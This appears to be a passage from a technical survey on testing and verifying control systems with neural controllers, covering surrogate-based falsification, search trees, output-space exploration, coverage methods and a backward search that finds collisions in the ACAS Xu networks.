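Large networks also make each simulation slower. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, cite neural controllers that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as linear ones. Their tool, Synthify, keeps the plant but replaces the network with a surrogate model, a short program that imitates the network's actions using one or a few linear controllers. For cruise control, such a program could use one linear formula when the road is clear and another when the lead car is close.

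Synthify also changes how the search handles a requirement with several parts. One of its test systems, a self-driving car, must keep its heading within 90° and stay less than 2 m from the centre of the road. This raises the same problem of scale as the transmission did. If the heading is 60° and the car is 0.5 m from the centre, the margins are 30 and 1.5, so the search works to reduce only the smaller margin, the distance. Even if every search finds a violation, all of them may be violations of the distance limit.

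Synthify therefore searches for a violation of one part at a time:

1. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, choose one of the parts at random. Otherwise, choose the part that currently looks most promising.
2. Run simulated annealing on the robustness of that part, with the program in place of the network.
3. Use the outcome to update the estimate of how promising each part is, and repeat.

The random choices keep the search returning to parts it has not yet broken. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two parts, each part would get at least 5% of the attempts.

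Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with PSY-TaLiRo, another established falsification tool, on eight control systems. Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average with the same number of attempts, and it completed them 5.6 times as fast. It found a single violation 12.8 times as fast and found 7.8 times as many violations in a fixed time. Its violations covered 137.7% more parts of the requirements. These percentages are relative, so an 83.5% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to about 73%.

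The program only approximates the network, so any violation found with it must be confirmed by a simulation with the real network. Violations that the program misses are harder to detect. A network may behave badly in a small region of the state space, for example because it had no training data there, and a few linear formulas fitted to its general behaviour may not reproduce this. Nothing would then direct a search with the program to that region. Surrogates of this kind are best at finding failures that follow from the network's overall strategy, such as braking too late, and could miss those that come from its irregularities. Neuron coverage might help find failures caused by irregularities, but only if the search runs the real network.

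### Learning the whole system

The method that Kötz and colleagues tested on the magnet replaces the plant as well as the controller. It starts from a single simulation with a random input and trains a neural ODE, a differential equation in which a neural network supplies the unknown part:

$$\dot x = f_{\text{known}}(x,u,t) + f_{\text{network}}(x,u,t).$$

Engineers can put any physics they already know into the first term, so the network has less to learn. Symbolic regression then searches for a short formula that reproduces the learned equation. An optimal control solver uses this formula to calculate an input signal that minimises robustness, and a simulation of the real system checks the result. If the requirement holds, the method adds the new trajectory to its data, retrains the neural ODE from scratch and repeats the process.

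Kötz and colleagues report that this takes orders of magnitude fewer simulations of the real system than methods that do not model its dynamics. It is therefore most useful when each simulation is slow, because training, symbolic regression and optimal control also take computing time. Synthify instead aims to make each simulation fast enough to run many of them.

Learning the whole system is harder when the system switches modes. A neural ODE of this type has to vary smoothly enough for its solutions to be unique, so it can only approximate an abrupt change in the dynamics. It also cannot represent the instant jump of a reset. Each check on the real system would reveal these errors, but the method might need many more rounds to correct them.

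## Vehicles among obstacles: growing a tree of reachable states

The searches described so far run every simulation from the beginning. If one test brings a car close to an obstacle after 30 seconds, the next test has to simulate those 30 seconds again and may not get close to the obstacle. A search tree stores the states that earlier simulations reached so that new simulations can start from them. The best-known version, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), comes from robotics, where it finds paths for robots among obstacles. Engineers who test controllers use it instead to find disturbances that drive the system into an unsafe state.

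### Growing the tree

The heated cabinet with its thermostat and timer shows how an RRT works on a hybrid system. The input is again the temperature of the shed's air, between 5 and 15 °C. The tree begins with the starting state as its only node and repeats four steps:

1. Sample a target at random, such as mode On at 24 °C with the timer at 4 minutes. The system need not be able to reach it.
2. Find the node nearest to the target. Suppose this is mode On at 21.1 °C with the timer at 3 minutes.
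3. Simulate a short step from that node, say one minute. Some versions draw the input at random. Others try several inputs and keep the one that ends closest to the target. Air at 5 °C would bring the cabinet to 21.5 °C and air at 15 °C would bring it to 22.4 °C, so these versions would keep the warmer air.
4. Add the new state to the tree, with a link to the node it came from and a record of the input.

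Following the links back from any node gives the input signal that leads to it, and for an unsafe node that signal is a counterexample. Unlike NExG, an RRT can aim at a state without training, because it only looks up the nearest state it has visited.

The tree's main advantage is that it keeps partial progress. Suppose reaching the unsafe set takes six correct steps in a row, and a random input has a one in ten chance of being correct at each step. Getting all six right with random signals takes a million attempts on average. A tree that always extended its most advanced node would need about ten attempts per step, or 60 in total. A real tree also spends many attempts extending other nodes, but it does not have to repeat the correct steps it has already found.

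### Why empty regions attract growth

The targets are spread evenly over the state space, but some nodes are nearest to more of them than others. For example, on a straight road 10 m long with nodes at 0, 1 and 2 m, the node at 0 m is nearest to targets in the first half metre, or 5% of the road. The node at 1 m is nearest to targets between 0.5 and 1.5 m, or 10%. The node at 2 m is nearest to all the rest, so the tree grows from it 85% of the time. Once the tree has a node at 3 m, that node is nearest to 75% of the targets, and the share of the node at 2 m drops to 10%.

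A node's Voronoi region is the set of points closer to that node than to any other. The tendency to extend nodes with large regions is called the Voronoi bias. On a flat map, nodes inside a cluster have small regions, while those at its edge have large ones that stretch into the open space.

The same bias wastes simulations if the system cannot enter the empty space. If there is a wall just beyond the node at 2 m, that node still receives 85% of the targets, but every step towards them stops at the wall. Corso and colleagues warn that path-planning methods may perform poorly when the reachable set is small compared with the state space, and that long runs may require prohibitively large trees.

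### Including the discrete mode

Distance is harder to define when the state includes a mode. Suppose the target is mode On at 24 °C, and the tree contains one node in Off at 23.6 °C and another in On at 22.4 °C. The node in On is the better choice, even though the node in Off is nearer in temperature, because with the burner off the cabinet can only cool, and it must fall to 18 °C before it enters On again.

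One remedy is to pick a mode at random first and compare only the nodes in that mode. A mode with five nodes then gets as many steps as a mode with five hundred. The algorithm also needs a rule for modes the tree has not yet entered, such as extending the nodes closest to a guard that leads to them.

A step can also cross a guard. If the cabinet is in On above 22 °C with the timer at 4.5 minutes, the burner goes out halfway through a one-minute step, and the new node is in Off. The simulator handles the switch, but the system can enter and leave a mode within a single step, and that visit adds no node to the tree. An engineer should therefore check the requirement along the whole step, not only at the nodes.

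### From motion planning to testing

Steven LaValle introduced the RRT for path planning in 1998. Esposito, Kim and Kumar were using it to test hybrid systems by 2004 and measured coverage by dispersion. In 2009 Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi combined a tree with a separate search over the discrete modes.

In 2007 Nahhal and Dang used star discrepancy, which compares a region's share of the points with its share of the volume, to guide the tree's growth. They divided the state space into boxes and calculated lower and upper bounds on the discrepancy instead of its exact value. Suppose four equal boxes hold 60, 25, 10 and 5 of a tree's 100 nodes. An even spread would put 25 in each, so the guided algorithm draws more of its targets from the last two boxes, whereas a plain RRT would draw equally from all four. Unreachable states are a problem here too, because if the system cannot enter the fourth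 box, that box will always be short of nodes and the algorithm will keep drawing targets from it.

### Trees that block themselves

Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, identify two weaknesses of RRTs as a falsification method. One is that extending a node can require a lot of repeated simulation, because many simulators can start only from the model's initial state and must replay all the input that led to the node. In a 30-second run, the average replay lasts about 15 seconds, and a one-second step then adds one second of new behaviour. A complete new run takes about twice as long but adds up to 30 seconds. Suspending a simulation and resuming it later would avoid the replay, but this is often impractical.

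The other weakness is that an RRT covers individual states, not the different ways of passing through them. Ernst and Fejlek show this with the equation $\dot y = u$, where $y$ starts at 0 and the input $u$ lies between −1 and 1. The requirement is that if $y$ ever exceeds 6, it must stay above −6 throughout the 30 seconds. A simple counterexample sets $u$ to 1 for just over 6 seconds, then to −1 for just over 12.

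However, the tree soon fills the reachable region. A target at $y=-7$ after 20 seconds is then nearest to a branch that went roughly straight down, so the RRT extends that branch rather than one that climbed first. In ten runs of up to 40,000 partial simulations each, the RRT never found a counterexample. Adding a flag to the state to record whether $y$ has exceeded 6 should help, because the flag acts as a discrete mode and the tree would explore the region separately for each value. But the tree would then be specific to one requirement.

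### Exploring whole output signals

Ernst and Fejlek's own algorithm, Output Space Exploration (OSE), keeps the Voronoi bias but applies it to complete output signals. It works as follows:

1. Draw one, two or three target points, with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Each consists of a time and an output value. The values come from a range that extends 20% beyond the observed outputs on each side.
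2. Among all earlier runs, find the one whose output passes closest to all the target points. The algorithm divides each difference by the observed range, so that outputs with large values do not dominate.
3. Copy that run's input and change each segment with probability 0.5. Most changes are moderate, but some are very large.
4. Simulate the new input from start to finish and store the result.

Two target points are enough to solve the problem above. If they are $y=8$ after 8 seconds and $y=-8$ after 26 seconds, the nearest run first rises and then falls, and changing its input can make the swing larger. OSE found a counterexample in all ten trials, while a version restricted to one target point found none.

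The algorithm never uses the requirement to choose a test, so one set of simulations can be checked against many requirements. Ernst and Fejlek checked 16 requirements on the equation $\dot y=u$, 40 on the automatic transmission and 18 on the line of five cars, with ten runs per method. The exploration methods had 20,000 simulations per run for the equation and 10,000 for each of the other systems, shared between all the requirements. The RRT had twice as many because its simulations are about half as long. Methods that minimise robustness had 2,500 simulations for each requirement. The table shows how many attempts succeeded.

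| Method | Equation, out of 160 | Transmission, out of 400 | Line of cars, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random inputs | 34 | 237 | 36 |
| Random inputs, mostly simple | 147 | 359 | 179 |
| Changes to a randomly chosen earlier run | 56 | 323 | 117 |
| RRT | 44 | 190 | 8 |
| OSE | 143 | 385 | 175 |
| Hill climbing on robustness | 160 | 382 | 129 |
| CMA-ES on robustness | 157 | 367 | 98 |

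The third row shows the effect of the Voronoi bias alone, since that method changes inputs exactly as OSE does but picks the earlier run at random. The bias more than doubled the successes on the equation and added 62 on the transmission and 58 on the cars. Random inputs that favour simple signals did about as well as OSE overall and often found counterexamples sooner. However, OSE broke one transmission requirement in six of ten runs, while the random inputs never broke it, so the two methods complement each other.

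That requirement also shows how OSE benefits from ignoring robustness. CMA-ES found a violation in 12 of 50 attempts. When the researchers combined the requirement with a second one, CMA-ES never found a violation, although the inputs that violated the first requirement would still have been counterexamples.

Ernst and Fejlek conclude that no optimiser outperformed the two best exploration methods. The figures support this for the line of cars, but hill climbing matched OSE on the transmission and beat the simple random inputs there. Hill climbing's average simulation counts add up to about 12,700 for all 40 transmission requirements, compared with OSE's 10,000. For the equation, they add up to only 2,900, compared with OSE's 20,000. Exploration is therefore most attractive when an engineer has many requirements to check, or one whose robustness is a poor guide.

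OSE's results also depend on which outputs it explores. For the transmission it used only the speed, and for the cars only the position of the lead car. Exploring the transmission by gear alone gave at most 352 successes. The researchers chose speed and lead-car position after trying alternatives on the same benchmarks, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on a new system.

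None of the three systems, as Ernst and Fejlek describe them, contains a neural network. OSE treats the system as a black box, so it would run unchanged on a system with a neural controller, but these results do not show how well OSE would perform there.

### A neural-controlled car on an obstructed track

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) tested a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car along a winding track without hitting obstacles or leaving the road. Once a second, the controller receives a scan from a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, as an image of 100 by 50 pixels. It then sets the car's acceleration and how fast the steering turns.

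In the cruise control tests, the search could choose any allowed acceleration for the lead car. Lidar images depend on where the car has already driven, so the search cannot choose them directly and has to vary the environment and let the simulator generate them. Elimelech and colleagues describe a rich environment with two kinds of variable. Parameters, such as the shape of the track, affect the whole run. Elements, such as obstacles, are additions that the car may perceive only when it is near them. The number of elements can vary, and their properties can be symbols as well as numbers.

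An environment and an initial state together form a scene. The method can search over both, but in the experiments the car always started from the same state, and only the positions of three round obstacles changed.

An ordinary RRT does not suit this problem, because the obstacles are in place before the car sets off and there is no disturbance to choose at each step. The car must also reach the end of the track, and a half-finished run says nothing about whether it will. Elimelech and colleagues therefore make each node a complete run, consisting of the obstacle positions, the car's trajectory and all the sensor readings. They call the method meta-planning. One version works as follows:

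1. Place the obstacles at random and simulate a complete run.
2. With probability 0.8, choose the stored run in which the car came closest to a collision. Otherwise, draw a random layout and choose the stored run with the most similar layout.
3. Shift a random subset of that run's obstacles by random amounts.
4. Find the first moment at which the changed layout would alter a sensor reading. Keep the trajectory up to that moment and simulate only the rest.
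5. Stop if the car crashes. Otherwise, store the new run and return to step 2.

The fourth step reduces the simulation needed because the lidar has a range of only 2 units. If the search moves an obstacle from 10 to 11 units along the track, the car cannot detect the change until it passes the 8-unit mark. The medium track is 15.7 units long, so about half the run is unchanged.

### Results on three tracks

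Elimelech and colleagues compared eight searches on tracks of three lengths, with 20 attempts each. The table gives the average number of layouts tested before a crash, followed by the average number of control steps simulated. The genetic algorithm repeatedly alters and combines its most promising layouts.

| Search | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random layouts | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
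| Genetic algorithm | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Tree, run chosen at random | 112 / 3,354 | 133 / 6,537 | 197 / 12,673 |
| Tree, nearest miss only | 78 / 2,509 | 115 / 5,503 | 143 / 10,372 |
| Tree, nearest miss or similar layout | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |
| Tree, as above but also comparing trajectories | 72 / 2,397 | 88 / 4,524 | 120 / 8,250 |

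On the long track, the version described above needed about a third as many control steps as uniform sampling. Most of the saving came from testing fewer layouts, 110 instead of 240. Reusing the start of earlier runs saved less, reducing the average from about 91 to 68 control steps per layout. On the short track, the tree that chose runs at random did worse than uniform sampling.

The averages are imprecise, with a standard error of about 22% for 20 attempts if the number of tests varies between attempts as it does in random sampling. The advantage of the best trees over uniform sampling on the long track is too large to be due to chance. Their advantage over Bayesian optimisation is less certain on any one track, although every tree in the table used fewer control steps than Bayesian optimisation on the medium and long tracks.

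Bayesian optimisation was also at a disadvantage because it ran with its software's default settings and treated the obstacles as numbered. Each layout of three identical obstacles therefore counted as six different inputs. A statistical model that treated these as equivalent might have learned faster. Elimelech and colleagues say that meta-planning will not always outperform other methods.

Uniform sampling found a crash in roughly one in 84 layouts on the short track and one in 240 on the long track, so crashes were not especially rare. The experiment does not show how the tree would perform on a controller that crashes in one layout in a million, where few runs would come close enough to a crash to guide the search.

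### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A crash shows a fault in the controller only if a better controller could have avoided it. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing method for distinguishing errors by the agent from environments in which even an ideal agent would fail.

The obstacles cannot completely block this track. Each is 0.2 units wide and the track is 1.6 units wide, so three obstacles side by side leave a gap of at least 0.25 units, which is wider than the 0.2-unit car. But the steering turns by at most 10 degrees per second, so the car may be unable to line up with the gap in time. Elimelech and colleagues report no check for layouts where this happens. An engineer could give a conventional path planner a full map of each failing layout. If the planner finds a safe path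 that the car can physically follow, the neural controller is at fault.

The obstacles in these tests also stand still. For moving traffic, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to find manoeuvres by one vehicle that cause others to crash. As Corso and colleagues note, many reinforcement learning methods need only a simulator that can reset and step forward, so they avoid having to restart it from a stored state.

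### Saved states and hidden memory

Both kinds of tree depend on restarting runs correctly. Elimelech and colleagues define the car's state as its position, heading, steering angle and speed, and the controller's action depends only on the current observation. Restoring the state is therefore enough to continue the run.

A recurrent controller, such as the steam condenser's, also has a memory. If the simulator restores the car's state but resets this memory, the rest of the run may be one that the real system could never produce, and the search could report a false crash or miss a real one. Each node must therefore also store the controller's memory and anything else that persists, such as filter values and the state of any random number generator. Rerunning each counterexample from the beginning exposes false crashes but doesn't find the missed ones.

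Memory also affects an ordinary RRT, because two nodes with the same position and speed can behave differently from then on if their memory differs. The RRT treats them as duplicates if its distance measure ignores memory, but including memory adds a dimension for every memory value.

### Choosing a distance

The distance measure determines which node the tree extends, and a poor measure can make the tree grow in the wrong direction. For example, two cars on opposite sides of a wall may be 1 m apart but need a long drive to meet. The engineer must also decide how many metres count as much as a 10-degree difference in heading.

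Elimelech and colleagues measure the distance between two layouts by taking random points inside the obstacles of one and averaging their distances to the nearest obstacle in the other, in both directions. Their most elaborate tree also adds the area between the paths driven in the two layouts, since different layouts can produce almost the same drive. This requires simulating each random layout that serves as a target. The elaborate tree needed about as many control steps as the simpler tree on the medium track and more on the others. Leaving the target simulations out of the count lowers its average on the long track from 8,250 control steps to 6,371, but this understates the testing involved, because those simulations could also have revealed a crash.

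Distances become less informative as dimensions are added. Three obstacles with two coordinates each give six dimensions. If 110 layouts were spread evenly over that space, neighbouring ones would be about $110^{-1/6} = 0.46$ of the full range apart, so even the stored layout nearest to a target would usually differ quite a lot from it. Ernst and Fejlek saw a similar limit in OSE, with a noticeable drop in success once its targets had five or more dimensions.

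### Complete in the limit

Under suitable conditions, an RRT is probabilistically complete, meaning that if a solution exists, the chance of finding it approaches 1 as the number of nodes grows without limit. Elimelech and colleagues expect their way of extending the tree to preserve this property. But the property is little reason to prefer a tree, because uniform random sampling also has it whenever the failing inputs make up a positive share of the space.

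It also gives no guarantee for a search of a given length. If one layout in 10,000 causes a crash, 1,000 uniform tests have a 90% chance of missing every crash. A tree may do better or worse, but nobody can calculate its chance of success without knowing where the failures lie. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) list guarantees on coverage and failure estimates as future work in their preprint.

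An engineer also cannot apply the $3/n$ bound for independent random tests to all of a tree's runs, because each new run depends on earlier ones. The tree that also compares trajectories partly avoids this problem, because it simulates a fresh random layout as a target in about a fifth of its iterations. If 1,000 iterations end without a crash, about 200 of the tests were independent, and these support an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of layouts that fail. The other 1,000 runs, which were built from earlier ones, do not tighten that bound.

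## Aircraft collision avoidance: from sampled encounters to the whole state space

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, bases each decision on only seven numbers, whereas a 5,000-pixel lidar image has far too many possible values to test them all. Engineers have tested ACAS Xu and related systems both by sampling encounters and by exhaustive search, so we can compare what each approach can establish.

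### The encounter and the advisories

ACAS Xu tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, when to turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, list its inputs:

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft | 0 to 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) |
| Direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
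| Heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| Speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, $\tau$ | nine settings from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | one of five |

Once a second, the system issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3° per second. It fails if the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally when $\tau$ is zero. This is a near mid-air collision, which researchers often call a collision even though the aircraft need not touch.

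The designers originally calculated the advisories offline and stored them in a very large lookup table. A set of 45 ReLU neural networks later replaced the table and took up about a thousandth of the space. There is one network for each combination of previous advisory and setting of $\tau$, and each has six layers of 50 neurons.

### Why the previous advisory makes the loop hybrid

Each advisory acts as a mode. In the weak-left mode, for example, the ownship turns left at 1.5° per second. After one second in a mode, the network for that mode selects the next one, so the guards are the regions of the input space in which the network selects each advisory. If the aircraft are at different altitudes, the system also switches from one group of networks to another as $\tau$ falls.

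Two encounters with the same positions, headings and speeds can therefore develop differently if their previous advisories differ. In one of Bak and Tran's simulations, the advisory alternates between strong right and weak right for four seconds, and a different network runs each time. A search has to store the previous advisory as part of the state, just as it does the memory of a recurrent controller.

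ACAS Xu is also harder to analyse than the ReLU controllers described earlier because it outputs one of five advisories rather than a continuous action. Those controllers give similar actions in nearby states, but with ACAS Xu two almost identical encounters can begin with turns in opposite directions.

### Coverage Explorer

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, generate tests that spread out over the state space. Their coverage score places a bell-shaped curve over each visited state and measures the area under the highest curve at each point:

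$$S(Y) = \int_B\ \max_{y \in Y}\ \mathcal{N}(P(y),\sigma^2)(b)\ db.$$

Here $Y$ is the set of visited states, $P$ selects the quantities of interest, $B$ is the range over which the engineer measures coverage, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curves. In an example with one quantity between 0 and 100, states at 20 and 60 score about 2. Adding a state at 25 raises the score only to 2.595, because its curve overlaps the one at 20. Repeating a state does not change the score, and no new test can lower it.

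The score is roughly a count of clearly different states, and it depends on $\sigma$ much as grid-cell coverage depends on cell size. The figures in the example imply $\sigma = 3$, which gives a maximum score of about 13.3, compared with about 40 for $\sigma = 1$. Sheikhi and Bak do not give $\sigma$ or the ranges for their test systems, so readers can use the scores to rank methods on the same system but not to tell how much of the space remains unexplored.

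The method first learns a surrogate model of the system:

1. Simulate the system with random inputs.
2. Group similar trajectories into clusters and keep the least similar ones from each cluster.
3. Fit a surrogate model to these trajectories.
4. Draw a tight flat-sided boundary around each cluster. Choose target states outside these boundaries but inside the smallest box that contains all the data, so that targets are new but not too far from what the model has learned.
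5. Discard most targets that lie close to a visited state.
6. Use the surrogate to calculate inputs that steer the system towards the remaining targets, simulate the real system with those inputs, and return to step 2 with the new trajectories.

After the last round, the method uses the same sampling and steering to generate the tests.

The surrogate is a linear model with extra variables, known as a Koopman model. For example, the system $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k$ and $y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k + x_k^2$ is nonlinear because of the square. If $z = x^2$ is added as a third variable, it follows $z_{k+1} = 0.81z_k$, the equation for $y$ becomes $y_{k+1} = 0.5y_k + z_k$, and all three equations are linear. Most systems would need infinitely many extra variables, so a practical model is only approximate, but it is still useful because a computer can quickly find good inputs for a linear model. The steering method,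 model predictive control, does this by minimising the predicted distance to the target.

For ACAS Xu, the search steers the intruder to different positions so that the ownship's networks have to respond. Sheikhi and Bak compared the coverage of their tests with that of random inputs and of the falsification tool S-TaLiRo or its Python version. The table shows average scores over ten rounds.

| System | Coverage Explorer | Random inputs | S-TaLiRo |
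|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 2,450 | 300 | 10 |
| ACAS Xu | 5,500 | 2,300 | 64 |
| Automatic transmission | 490 | 190 | 360 |

The advantage over random inputs is large on all three systems. Each method generated the same number of tests, but Sheikhi and Bak do not say whether this number includes the simulations used to train the surrogate.

The comparison with S-TaLiRo is less informative. For ACAS Xu, S-TaLiRo had to falsify the requirement that the ownship's horizontal coordinate is never zero, but the ownship typically starts at zero. A run that starts there breaks the requirement at once, so S-TaLiRo could falsify it with little exploration. The car experiment had the same problem, because its requirement was that neither position coordinate is ever zero, and both start at zero. On the transmission, S-TaLiRo had a realistic requirement about fourth gear and covered nearly twice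 as much as random inputs did.

Sheikhi and Bak report only coverage, not how many collisions or other violations each method found. Better coverage of relative positions would not necessarily reveal many collisions. A circle with a radius of 500 feet takes up less than 0.007% of the area within ACAS Xu's range, so a search that spreads the intruder evenly over that area will seldom place it close enough to collide.

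### Searching for the most likely collision

Coverage gives the same weight to an encounter that happens every day as to one that may never happen. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure. Corso and colleagues define this as the sequence of disturbances $d$ with the highest probability $p(d)$ among those that make the system fail:

$$\max_d\ p(d) \quad \text{such that } d \text{ causes a failure}.$$

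A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances step by step and tries to maximize its total reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the reward for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. At each step, the agent receives the logarithm of the probability of what just happened. It also receives an infinite penalty if the run ends without a near mid-air collision. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely run that ends in a near mid-air collision has the highest total reward.

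Suppose one collision takes 20 steps, each with a probability of 0.5. Its total reward is −13.9. Another takes 19 ordinary steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and one rare event, such as a badly wrong sensor reading, with a probability of 0.0001. Its total reward is −11.2, so it is about 14 times as likely as the first, and the agent should prefer it despite the rare event.

An infinite penalty, like a pass-or-fail check, gives the search no guidance until it has found a collision. Corso and colleagues note that the distance by which the aircraft miss each other is a common score for this kind of problem. They also describe an objective that combines a safety score with a bonus for likely disturbances.

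The ACAS X simulator includes models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, so setting every disturbance directly would be complicated. The agent instead chooses seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generators. An engineer can replay a failure from its list of seeds. However, neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot move from a near miss towards a failure by changing a seed slightly.

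*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that researchers used the method to test prototypes of ACAS X from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They searched for likely near mid-air collisions between two and three aircraft, compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace, and passed their results to the developers. The prototypes used lookup tables, not neural networks. The method needs only a simulator, so it would work the same way on the compressed ACAS Xu, but the 2018 results are not evidence about its networks.

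The search result also depends on the probability model. If the model sets the probability of late pilot responses too low, the search will give too little weight to collisions that follow from them.

### Searching backwards from every collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the neural version of ACAS Xu prevents all collisions under favourable conditions. They assumed that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Collisions are easier to avoid under these assumptions than in real flight, so a safe system should at least prevent them here.

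One method places a rounding step in front of the networks. It divides relative position, heading and speed into small cells and gives the networks the same representative value for every state in a cell. Each network then has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run it on all of them. The method works with any size or type of network, as long as there are few input variables.

The search runs backwards, because the set of collisions is much smaller than the set of possible starting states. With cells 500 feet wide, four cells cover the positions that count as a collision. A ring just one cell wide around the edge of the system's range would need about 760. Bak and Tran began with these divisions:

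| Quantity | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Relative position, in 500-foot cells | 4 |
| Speed of the ownship, in steps of 100 feet per second | 11 |
| Speed of the intruder, in steps of 100 feet per second | 12 |
| Relative heading, in steps of 1.5° | 240 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |
| Vertical motion (same altitude throughout, or converging) | 2 |

Multiplying these gives 1,267,200 sets of collision states. For each set, the algorithm does the following:

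1. Calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advisory that was in force. This is exact, because for a fixed turn rate the motion is a linear transformation that a computer can reverse.
2. Find all the cells that overlap this earlier set. For each of the five advisories that might have come before, run the corresponding network on each cell.
3. Keep only the cells where the network really does issue the advisory assumed in step 1.
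4. If one of these cells lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the algorithm has found a path from an allowed starting state to a collision. Otherwise, go back another second from the cells that remain.
5. If no cells remain, no path leads to this set of collisions.

A path found this way may exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore take a starting state from it and simulate the original system without rounding. If there is no collision, they halve the cell sizes in turn and search again.

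They prove that this process eventually either finds a real collision or proves the rounded system safe. The main part of the proof assumes that all the states in some small ball of starting states receive the same advisories and end in a collision. Since each second of motion is reversible, these states fill a region with positive volume when they reach the collision zone. As in the theorem by Adimoolam and colleagues, a small enough cell must fit inside that region, though the required size can't be known in advance. Tracing that cell back leads to a real collision. Halving all the cell sizes once multiplies the number of starting sets by 32, to about 40 million.

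### A collision that the system caused

The first division was already fine enough. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. These collisions also occurred in the original system, which does no rounding.

In one of them, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and the intruder approaches from behind and to the left at 1,100 feet per second, close to the speed of sound. They start 61,462 feet apart. If both had flown straight, the intruder would have crossed behind the ownship and passed about 4,260 feet away (calculated from the published starting values). But after seven seconds, the system advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for most of a minute, and the ownship turns almost 90° into the intruder's path. Sixty-one seconds after the start, the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

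Bak and Tran use this case to criticise a common way of evaluating such systems, which is to compare the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system that prevents many collisions can do well on this measure even if it causes a few new ones.

Other collisions have different causes. In one, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the slow ownship cannot get away in time. A longer range might help, though it would probably require retraining the networks. In another, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180° to 180°. Both angles are directly behind the ownship, but the network's input jumps by 360. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

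### What random encounters would have shown

Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters under the same assumptions, in 100 batches of 1.5 million for each type of vertical motion. The table compares the collisions the two methods found, with speeds in feet per second.

| | Same altitude | Converging altitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 1.5 million random encounters | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in a random collision | 452 | 343 |
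| Fastest ownship in a collision found backwards | 882 | 964 |

At the same altitude, about one random encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision, so random testing would have been enough to show that the system is unsafe. But it would have been misleading about when the system is unsafe. Even in 150 million such encounters, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390. An engineer who relied on the random tests to restrict the system to slower intruders would have left this collision possible.

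The backward search does not show how often such collisions would happen. Many of them involve a slow drone and a very fast intruder that never changes course, a combination that may be rare in real airspace. An earlier evaluation of the networks, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise, estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000 encounters. Bak and Tran point out that such a figure does not separate collisions caused by the noise from those caused by the system itself.

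### A proof for fast aircraft

Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran repeated the analysis with speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and smaller cells. The algorithm checked 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it found a real path to a collision.

The proof applies to the system with rounding, so the original networks could still behave differently within a cell. An engineer could remove this gap by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, though this usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

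The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. At the highest speeds, two aircraft flying towards each other get 2,400 feet closer in that time. The collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say standard techniques could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets to include the motion between checks.

### Sets that grow too large

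Set-based reachability avoids rounding. It starts with a continuous set of states, bounds the network's output over that set, uses these bounds to enclose every state the plant could reach next, and repeats. As with other verification tools, the result is a proof of safety only if the enclosures never touch the unsafe set. The method can also allow for noisy sensors or delayed pilot responses by enlarging the sets.

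The enclosures are usually larger than the true reachable sets, and the excess can build up. Suppose a plant follows $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$ and the controller sets $u_k = -0.5x_k$. Each step halves the state, so a state in $[-1, 1]$ moves to one in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. A simple method that bounds $x$ and $u$ separately ignores that they always have opposite signs. It adds $[-1, 1]$ to $[-0.5, 0.5]$ and obtains $[-1.5, 1.5]$. After ten steps, its enclosure extends to about 58 in each direction, while the true states lie within 0.001 of zero.

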